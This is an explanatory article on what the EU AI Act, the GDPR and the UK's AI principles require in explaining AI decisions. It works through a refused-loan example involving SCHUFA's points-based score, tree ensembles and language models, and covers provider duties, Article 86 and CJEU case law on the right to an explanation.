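# Explaining AI systems under the EU AI Act and the UK's AI principles: what developers must provide, and why it is hard

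## What counts as an explanation, and why learned models do not come with one

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how an AI system works and why it produced a particular result. It became a legal concern once banks, employers and public bodies began to rely on systems that nobody had programmed rule by rule. The European Union's AI Act and the United Kingdom's AI principles both call for such systems to be understandable, though with very different legal force. The European Commission, on its page *AI Act*, says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated a job applicant or a benefit claimant unfairly.

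### One refused loan and three systems

Suppose Lena, who lives in Germany, asks her bank for a loan of €10,000 and the bank refuses. Fourteen months ago she paid a phone bill so overdue that the phone company had reported it. Eight months ago she moved flat. The bank might have scored her application with a points table, an ensemble of decision trees or a large language model, and what anyone can tell her about the refusal depends heavily on which one it used.

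In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency, introduced a score that is the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. For payment defaults, a person with none on record gets 264 points. A person who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Lena therefore gets 135. Suppose that her twelve criteria add up to 640 and that the bank requires at least 700 for a loan. Anyone with the table can work out on paper that the old phone bill lowers her score by 129 points, and that without it she would have 769 and get the loan. On the second anniversary of the settlement, her score will rise only to 657. It will reach 769 when the entry is deleted, at the latest three years after settlement, if nothing else changes. The table also shows how much each criterion matters relative to the others. According to Expatica, having no current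 instalment loans is worth at most 61 points, less than a quarter of the points for a clean payment record.

SCHUFA attributes this clarity to using fewer scores and criteria and to making each criterion affect the score in a way that people can easily follow. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the number of data attributes fell from about 250 to twelve.

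A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (has the applicant settled a default in the past two years? has she lived at her address for less than a year?) that ends in a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Each tree is as readable as the points table, but with 500 trees of six questions each, Lena's score depends on 3,000 answers, and the same fact about her appears in dozens of places, combined with different facts each time. Suppose one tree takes off 20 points when an applicant has both a settled default and a recent move, and nothing when she has only one of them. Lena would get all 20 points back without the move, and also without the default, so counting the full effect of each gives a total of 40. The tree doesn't determine how to divide the 20 points between the two facts, and the ensemble has hundreds of such trees.

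A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The bank could give it a year of Lena's bank statements and ask for a risk rating. Research on this is recent. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) dates the arrival of modern language models in default prediction to 2021, and cites work by Kriebel and Stitz in which even borrowers' short loan descriptions considerably improved the forecasts. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, found 60 relevant papers from 2020 to 2025 in a field that also uses analyst reports and company disclosures. Lena's bank can see the statements that went in, the rating that came out, and several billion numbers in between, none of which has a label such as "rent" or "irregular income". If the bank asks the model for reasons, it will get a fluent paragraph,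 but that paragraph may have nothing to do with how the model produced the rating.

### How training produces a model that nobody wrote

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly correcting them on past cases. The AI Act, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training data as data for fitting an AI system's "learnable parameters".

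A model with one parameter illustrates the procedure. It predicts a 0.05 risk of default for everybody and adds an amount *w* for people with a settled default on record. *w* starts at an arbitrary 0.10. The training program takes a past borrower with such a record who failed to repay. The model predicted 0.15 and the right answer was 1, so the program raises *w* by a fiftieth of the 0.85 error, to 0.117. The next such borrower repaid, so the new prediction of 0.167 was too high, and the program lowers *w* by the same rule to about 0.114. If one in five people with a settled default later fail to repay, then after many thousands of borrowers *w* hovers near 0.15, which brings the predicted risk for this group to about 0.20.

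A developer can tell what 0.15 means even though nobody chose it. The same is true of a points table, whose points may also have been derived from data, because its form ensures that each number can be read by itself. In a language model, the same kind of correction is applied to billions of parameters at once. They are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before, so the effect of any one parameter depends on a great many others. The program calculates which direction would have reduced the error for each parameter and adjusts it slightly that way. Most of the errors it corrects are in predicting the next fragment of a text and have nothing to do with credit, so the ability to rate a bank statement is a by-product. A tree ensemble is built differently, but the result is similar. The program tries many possible questions and keeps those that best separate borrowers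 who repaid from borrowers who did not. In a common variety, it grows each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

The developer chooses the data, the form of the model, the measure of error and when to stop training. The developer can also print out every parameter, but will find no rule of the form "refuse if" among them. The parameters are the result of millions of small corrections, and their combined effect on Lena depends on how her data interact. In a neural network (the kind of model that language models are), one internal unit can also serve several unrelated purposes. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) states that, through training, systems often develop forms of inference that their programmers did not envisage, which makes the logic behind their outputs hard to explain.

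The UK government adds that in many settings this poses no substantial risk, and that some AI decisions may be no harder to explain than a comparable human one. The comparison is partly fair, since a loan officer who refuses Lena on a hunch can also give a tidy reason afterwards. It is less reassuring when a bank runs one model on every application, because a quirk that no one understands affects every applicant it touches in the same way.

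### Transparency, interpretability, explanation, faithfulness

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) observes that writers often treat interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms of explainability. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the AI Act. They found that no two had fully compatible concepts of transparency and that three had no clear definition of it.

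*Transparency* here means giving people the information they need about a system, whether or not that includes how the model computes its output. The UK government uses the word in much the same way, and gives the example of telling people how, when and for which purposes an organisation uses AI. The AI Act describes transparency more broadly. Recital 27, one of the non-binding paragraphs that precede the articles, includes traceability and explainability, as well as making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system and informing them of their rights (quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, a page of commentary on the Act). In the technical literature, the word can have a much stricter meaning. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves it for models whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. A bank has been transparent in the sense used here if it tells Lena that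 it used a language model, which statements it used the model on, the error rate and how she can complain, even if nobody knows how the model arrived at her rating.

*Interpretability* is how well a person can understand how a model gets from input to output. The points table has a lot of it and the language model very little. Interpretability does not depend on disclosure. If the bank kept its table secret, the model would still be interpretable, but Lena would learn nothing about how it works.

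An *explanation* is an answer to someone's question about why a system gave an output or why a decision came out as it did. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) adopts a definition of this kind because it fits the way lawyers use the word. The paper notes that a legal explanation need not fit one individual's way of thinking, since the law can address an "average" patient or customer. Still, its audience must be able to use it. The 3,000 answers behind Lena's ensemble score might help an engineer find a bug, but they do not explain the score to Lena.

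*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Suppose the bank uses the ensemble and tells Lena that her recent move was decisive. An employee reruns the application with ten years at the same address, and the score does not change. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) holds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that the altered inputs used to test an explanation must be of a kind that training prepared the model to handle. An unrealistic application, such as one from a two-year-old with a mortgage, would reveal little about how the model treats Lena. Faithfulness also does not guarantee fairness. Sovrano and colleagues note that if a model discriminates, a faithful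 explanation shows the discrimination.

### Three questions and the people who ask them

When Lena asks why the bank refused her, she could have any of these questions in mind:

- How does the system work in general?
- Why did the model give this output?
- Why did the organisation take this decision?

Her score of 640 can be explained by adding up her points in the table. Explaining the refusal also requires the cut-off of 700, which the bank chose and which is not part of the model. Other reasons may include her income, how much risk the bank was willing to take that quarter, or an employee who could have overruled the score but did not. An EU expert group therefore asks for explanations of how far a system shapes an organisation's decision-making and why the organisation uses it, in a text reproduced by the European research project PANELFIT.

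Complaints about Germany's new SCHUFA score show that people can want different kinds of explanation. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, draws on cases that reached advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people could not find out which factors had lowered their score. Others knew the criteria and objected to them. One man wanted to know what his flat had to do with his finances, and another could not see why an old credit card should count in anyone's favour. A more careful tally of the points would not have helped either of them, because they were asking why the rule existed. The federation selected striking cases, so the report does not show how common such complaints are.

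Lena's lender may never have looked at her published score of 640 points, so even a flawless account of that score might not explain the lender's decision. In September, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) relayed findings that SCHUFA also uses scores consumers do not see. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) mentions further models, some of them more complex, including a separate one for mortgages. According to Huertas, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched by March 2026, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028.

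Other people have questions about the same refusal. The AI Act calls the bank the *deployer*, the organisation using the system under its own authority. The *provider* is the company that developed the system and put it on the market under its own name. Lena is an *affected person*, someone an organisation makes a decision about with the help of an AI system.

| Who asks | Main question | What they need |
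|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the bank) | How does the system work in general? | Its purpose, its accuracy for different kinds of applicant, and the situations in which staff should not rely on it |
| Human reviewer (a loan officer) | Why did the model give this output? | Reasons specific enough to check against the file and to disagree with |
| Affected person (Lena) | Why did the organisation take this decision? | The main factors in plain language, the part the system played, and enough detail to correct an error or contest the result |
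| Regulator | All three | Documents, records and test results that show whether the companies kept to the law and who is responsible for a failure |
| Developer (at the provider) | Why did the model give this output, here and in similar cases? | Access to the model's internals and its errors, in order to find faults and repair them |

The UK government illustrates the same spread with a self-driving car. The engineer has to understand the system's decision-making well enough to test and refine it, the passenger well enough to use the car safely, and, after an accident, the regulator well enough to allocate responsibility. One aim of the EU AI Act, stated in *Recital 72* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works and to evaluate it. All seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues examined call for transparency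 suited to its audience, but only four explicitly mention testing and auditing bodies, and only two deal specifically with regulators.

### The two frameworks

EU legislators built the AI Act as product-safety law, with the same terms as the rules for lifts and toys. A provider places a system on the market, a conformity assessment establishes whether it meets the requirements, and a CE marking declares that it does. Duties depend on a company's role and on the risk. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk: banned uses, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and the large remainder with little or no risk. Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan is high-risk, which brings duties to document the system, instruct deployers and give affected people an explanation. The Act has already changed once in important respects, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*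 (2026), which was adopted on 8 July and has been in force since 27 July. The regulation responds partly to delays in setting up national authorities and in the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary of the changes, it postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for listed uses such as credit scoring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

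The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act. In March 2023 the government set out five principles, one of them "appropriate transparency and explainability", and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. It did not create a new AI regulator or put the principles into statute. How much explanation is appropriate depends on the risk and on what is technically achievable. The government said this initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. The binding rules are in other laws, above all data protection law, which attaches special rights to solely automated decisions, meaning significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Someone in the UK seeking an explanation of such a decision would have to start with data protection law.

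## What the EU AI Act asks of those who build high-risk systems

Suppose a software company developed the scoring system that Lena's bank uses. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and has most of the duties for high-risk systems. The bank is the deployer and has fewer. The provider must first determine whether the system is high-risk, because nearly all of these duties apply only to systems in that category.

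### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The EU narrowed this route in 2026, so AI that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

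The other route to high-risk status is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Lena's case falls under it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the list includes systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

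To count as high-risk, software must first be an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to generate an output. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a points table that a committee drew up by hand would fall outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a table whose points a program fitted to past loans. Points tables, the easiest scoring method to explain, may therefore be exempt from the duty to make systems understandable.

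The provider classifies its own system, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this strictly to general-purpose systems. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses among the chatbot's intended purposes. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows a bank rating applicants with the product. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules.

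The bank also becomes a provider under Article 25 if it changes a chatbot's intended purpose by using it to rate loan applicants. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help by sharing documentation, known failure modes and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the bank could be responsible for documenting the logic of a system that it cannot inspect. The Act also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it. It is unclear how this requirement fits with the maker's exemption.

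Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that sorts Lena's uploads into payslips, contracts and identity papers would probably qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's economic situation or reliability. Credit scoring is profiling, so a company that sells credit scores cannot use the exemption, even if the score plays only a small part in the bank's decision. Hogan Lovells explains that human oversight does not change what a system is for,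 so a provider cannot gain the exemption by having a person approve each result.

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. A provider relying on it must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Before the 2026 amendment, the database entry had to summarise the grounds for the exemption. Now the provider only has to name the condition it relies on, so outsiders cannot see its reasoning.

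The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) gives the original deadline as 2 February. The consultation closed on 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), an article by a compliance company, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, but there was no sign of them by late November. They will not be binding, and they deal only with classification. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the duties themselves.

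### What the provider must document, record and build

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Annex IV lists its contents. They include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. For a points table, the provider can attach the table. For an ensemble of trees, it can describe how the program grew them and which facts about applicants matter most on average. For a language model, it can describe the architecture, the training data, the instructions given to the model and the tests it passed. That accurately describes how the system was made and what it is meant to do, but it does not explain how the model got from Lena's bank statements to her rating. Annex IV does not clearly require the provider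 to explain this.

The documentation is for authorities and for the outside bodies that assess some systems. Lena has no right to see it. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may use a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. Annex IV also requires the provider to assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. A company that offers no explanations must therefore still document why its customers can do without them.

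Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people spot risks, monitor the system after sale and check how it operates when deployers use it. The Act lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, so a credit-scoring provider has to decide what to record, and its choice limits what anyone can find out later. If the log holds Lena's input data and the model version, an engineer can rerun her application with ten years at the same address and see whether the score changes. The time and the score of 640 alone would not be enough for this test. With a language model, the engineer would also need the exact instructions and settings, because the same statements can produce a different rating on a second run. Providers and deployers must generally keep logs for at least six months. Banks keep them as part of the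 records that financial services law requires.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, using measures built into the system, measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the loan officer has to be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
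- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available";
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

The third item comes closest to requiring an explanation of an individual output, but the word "available" weakens it. If no tool gives reliable reasons for a language model's ratings, the provider can argue that there was none to take into account. A later section covers experiments on whether reviewers make better decisions when they have such tools.

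The provider must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces the amended article, these must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the deployer can expect, the circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, the oversight measures and the necessary maintenance. Where appropriate, they also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. For example, a loan officer who reads that the model is wrong twice as often about people with less than a year of bank history can tell which scores to distrust without knowing how the model works internally.

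### How much transparency is enough

The main duty is in Article 13(1), which requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it ...". The word "interpret" could mean two things here. Suppose the provider reports in the manual that, of 1,000 past applicants who scored between 620 and 660, 80 defaulted within two years. The loan officer can then read Lena's 640 as a risk of about one in twelve. That is enough if interpreting a score means knowing what the number stands for, and the provider could do the same for a points table, an ensemble or a language model. But it doesn't help the officer if interpreting a score means knowing why Lena got 640 and someone else got 769.

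The rest of the article does not settle the matter. Under Article 13(3)(b)(iv), the instructions must describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Point (vii) adds information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Both points begin with "where applicable", a qualifier that does not appear in Article 13(1).

*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023), written before the Act's adoption, argued that an opaque model can comply. It argued that the Act neither banned black-box systems nor required explanation techniques, and that it relied on documentation and human oversight. The final wording supports this view well. Providers must describe explanation capabilities "where applicable", a qualifier that would make little sense unless some lawful high-risk systems had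 none. The drafting history also supports it. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have required providers to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable, so that users could explain decisions to the people affected. That wording was dropped during the negotiations.

Panigutti and colleagues were responding to a debate in which some commentators expected that providers would have to replace black-box models with transparent ones. Those who take this stricter view can argue that Article 13(3) only lists what belongs in a manual, so a qualifier there cannot easily cancel the design requirement in Article 13(1). Point (vii) also supports their reading, because if "where applicable" made that information optional, a provider could leave out what deployers need to do what Article 13(1) says they must be able to do. They can also cite the non-binding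 aim in Recital 72 that deployers understand how a system works. Sovrano and colleagues likewise treat the Act as containing explainability requirements, though this does not commit them to the view that opaque models are unlawful.

The Act's text gives little support for reading it as a general ban on opaque models. But a good manual may not always be enough, because Article 13(1) ties transparency to appropriate use, and uses differ. A bank that only wants to forecast losses across 50,000 loans can work with default rates. A loan officer who must catch mistaken refusals needs some reason to suspect that a particular score is wrong, and the default rate for everyone scoring between 620 and 660 does not provide one. A provider that supplies only average figures for credit decisions about individuals would be taking a legal risk.

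The bank may also have to tell Lena things that the provider need not tell the bank. Article 13(1) ties the required degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. For the bank, those include following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, and assessing its impact on fundamental rights before first use. Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer, is in a different chapter and so is not one of those duties. A bank could therefore buy a system that complies with Article 13 and still lack the information for an explanation under Article 86. Its lawyers might argue that the bank cannot "use appropriately" output it cannot explain to a customer. The bank would be safer if the purchase contract required the provider to supply the explanations it needs.

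### When the duties begin

Chapter III contains the rules on high-risk systems. The European Union postponed only its first three sections, which cover the classification rules, the requirements for the systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. In *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service expects the Act to be fully effective in August 2028, although some older systems have longer to comply.

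| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance and most penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the disclosure duties in Article 50 and the right in Article 86 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
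| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Machinery is a special case. Its AI rules will come through additions to the EU's machinery regulation, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

Article 111(2) may matter as much for explanations as the dates. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date for its category only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the amending regulation adds that if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of an opaque credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore still sell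 identical copies in 2029 without meeting Article 13. Providers often retrain such models on fresh data, and because the recital mentions only an unchanged design, it is unclear whether retraining ends the exemption. If it does not, many lenders could use opaque systems for years after the rules begin.

### Whether the right to an explanation already applies

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the amended Article 113 sets no later date for it. The right it grants therefore took effect 16 months before the rules that define the systems it covers.

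Lena probably could not use Article 86 yet. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, applies only from 2 December 2027. A lawyer for Lena could argue that the list is already published and includes credit scoring, and that the legislators would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it.

Article 111(2) is a harder obstacle to overcome. Except for the bans, it limits how the whole regulation applies to "operators" of older high-risk systems, and the Act counts deployers as operators. Every credit-scoring system now in use reached the market before December 2027. Read literally, the provision means that Lena's bank owes her no explanation under Article 86 today, and may owe her none later if the system's design stays the same. Lawyers could argue that an individual right should not depend on the age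 of the bank's software, but the wording is against them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively. Until it does, data protection law is the firmer basis for a request. The next section covers both Article 86 and data protection law.

### Fines

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to deployers that breach their duties under Article 26, such as the duty to use the system according to its instructions. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

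For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union extended this rule to small mid-caps in 2026. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, this cut the maximum fine for breaching Article 13 from €15 million to €3 million. The amendment also applied these fines to breaches of the duties to share information along the supply chain, so a model maker that wrongly withholds documentation from the provider of a credit-scoring system can now be fined.

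Article 86 is not on that list. A bank that refuses to explain a decision would face whatever penalty its member state sets for other infringements, so the penalty could differ between countries. The exception is for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, where the Office can fine companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

### The missing standards

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but companies that follow one cited in the Official Journal are presumed to comply. That presumption would be very useful for a term as open as "sufficiently transparent".

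In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Marcelin reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. A quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, but not how understandable a credit score has to be.

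The most relevant draft series, prEN 18229, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until the standards on these subjects are final and cited, following them gives providers no presumption of compliance, and some basic questions have no agreed answers. For example, it is unsettled whether a credit-scoring system must give reasons for each score or whether error rates suffice. If the system gives reasons, there is no agreed test of whether they are faithful to the model. There is also no agreed standard for how often a loan officer must interpret the output correctly for oversight to count as effective.

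The provider has to answer these questions itself, and for credit scoring nobody outside the company checks the answers before the system goes on sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. Annex IV requires a provider that applies no harmonised standards to describe in detail how it has met the Act's requirements. An authority may first judge the answers years later, when it investigates a complaint.

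*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests what such a solution could look like. It proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation, saying what the recipient may conclude from it. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old and tells her that she would get it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She saves for two years, but the model may treat a 34-year-old differently, and the explanation did not warn her of this. A card would state which changes leave the advice valid and which may invalidate it. Like Article 13, the proposal puts the burden on the provider. The paper claims only that cards might help with some of the Act's provisions, and a provider that adopted them would still have to persuade a regulator that they were enough.

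## What a person affected by a decision can demand in the EU

Lena probably cannot use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and also contains a right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified in 2025. A directive on consumer credit contains another. These laws cover different decisions, and it is hardest to tell which applies when a model produces a score and an employee signs the refusal, as happens at many banks.

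### When Article 86 applies

The right to an explanation depends on who took the decision, what it was based on, how serious its effects are and whether the person considers them harmful (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the amended text).

The decision has to come from the deployer. If Lena's bank runs the scoring system itself, it is clearly the deployer. But if a credit agency runs the system and sells the bank a score, the agency uses the system under its own authority, while the bank refuses the loan and may never have operated the system. It is unclear from Article 86 whether either would have to answer Lena. A court could treat the bank as the deployer because it acts on the output, but the wording does not guarantee this.

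The decision must also rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure, one of the eight areas on that list, which includes safety systems for electricity and water supply. It also doesn't cover AI in regulated products, so a patient cannot use it to ask how a scanner's software affected her treatment. Systems that qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3) are excluded too. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an essay from a Dutch research programme, warns that companies may claim this exemption for systems that should count as high-risk, and that nobody would then have to explain them.

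The right applies even if the system did not make the decision alone, and Article 86 sets no minimum for how much the decision must have relied on its output. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, but that word does not appear in the article.

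The effects must be legal or similarly significant. The phrase comes from the GDPR, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Finally, the person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Lena could point to discrimination, or to consumer protection, which BEUC notes is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. AlgoSoc reads this condition as sparing deployers from explaining systems with trivial effects. But the article refers to what the affected person considers harmful, so a bank could not refuse Lena an explanation just because it sees no harm.

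### What the deployer would have to explain

A deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, the bank might tell Lena that software scored her application before anyone read it, that the bank refuses applicants below 700 unless an employee finds grounds for an exception, and that the employee found none. The main elements would include her score, the old phone bill and the cut-off.

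The article doesn't mention how the model works internally. A bank that used a language model could therefore describe the model's role precisely and still struggle to explain the main elements of the decision. If the rating determined the decision and nobody knows what the rating was based on, "your rating was too low" is accurate but gives Lena nothing to dispute.

Simona Demková, a legal scholar at Leiden University, thinks such thin answers would probably satisfy Article 86. In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, she imagines an officer who refuses someone permission to travel after a search in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visa-exempt visitors. The officer says that the search led to the refusal and that a person checked the result. The traveller still can't tell whether the profiling behind the result was discriminatory, and neither can the officer. Demková blames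 Article 86 for putting the duty to explain on the deployer alone, although the provider knows far more about the system. She proposes reading the article as requiring deployers to consult the provider before they answer. For public authorities, she also relies on their separate duty to give reasons that a person can use in an appeal and a court can review.

Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) acknowledges in a manual for businesses that Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions. The ministry has also published a template that consumers can use to request an explanation. They can only send a request if they know that AI played a part in the decision, and the AI Act's duty to tell them starts in December 2027. BEUC wants the Commission's guidelines to have deployers explain significant decisions without being asked.

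### The older right in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

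Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone the right to ask a *controller* (the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how to process personal data) whether it takes decisions of this kind. If it does, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for the person.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase covered the reasons for an individual decision. The argument against, as Radtke sets it out in *Right to explanation*, is that the GDPR uses the same words for the notice a company gives before it decides anything, and such a notice can only describe the system in general. Radtke replies that this reading would make a request after the decision pointless, because the person would receive the same general description again.

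Another difficulty was that one company often calculates a score and another makes the decision. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask, since the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. AlgoSoc points out that the judgment brings partly automated procedures under Article 22 if the automated part plays a determining role.

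### A phone contract for €10 a month

The fullest account of what a controller must explain is in the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret excused it from saying more.

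The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score. The explanation also seemed to be wrong, because the score it had given her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

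The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and this time the court in Vienna needed to know exactly what to order. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

- the personal data that it had used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
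- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

A company with a points table like SCHUFA's new one could fit the four items on two pages. The formula for an ensemble of trees would consist of several hundred trees. A language model's formula would have billions of parameters and no separate value for each factor.

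### What the Court requires of an explanation

The CJEU reasoned from the purpose of the information and did not adopt the expert's list. The information is meant to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do well without understanding the reasons. At paragraph 57 the Court therefore settled the old dispute over whether a right to an explanation exists. It recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for the person concerned.

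Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Under paragraph 59, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The second item on the expert's list would therefore have been useless to CK by itself. The Court prefers simple ways of conveying the rationale or the criteria, and a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm.

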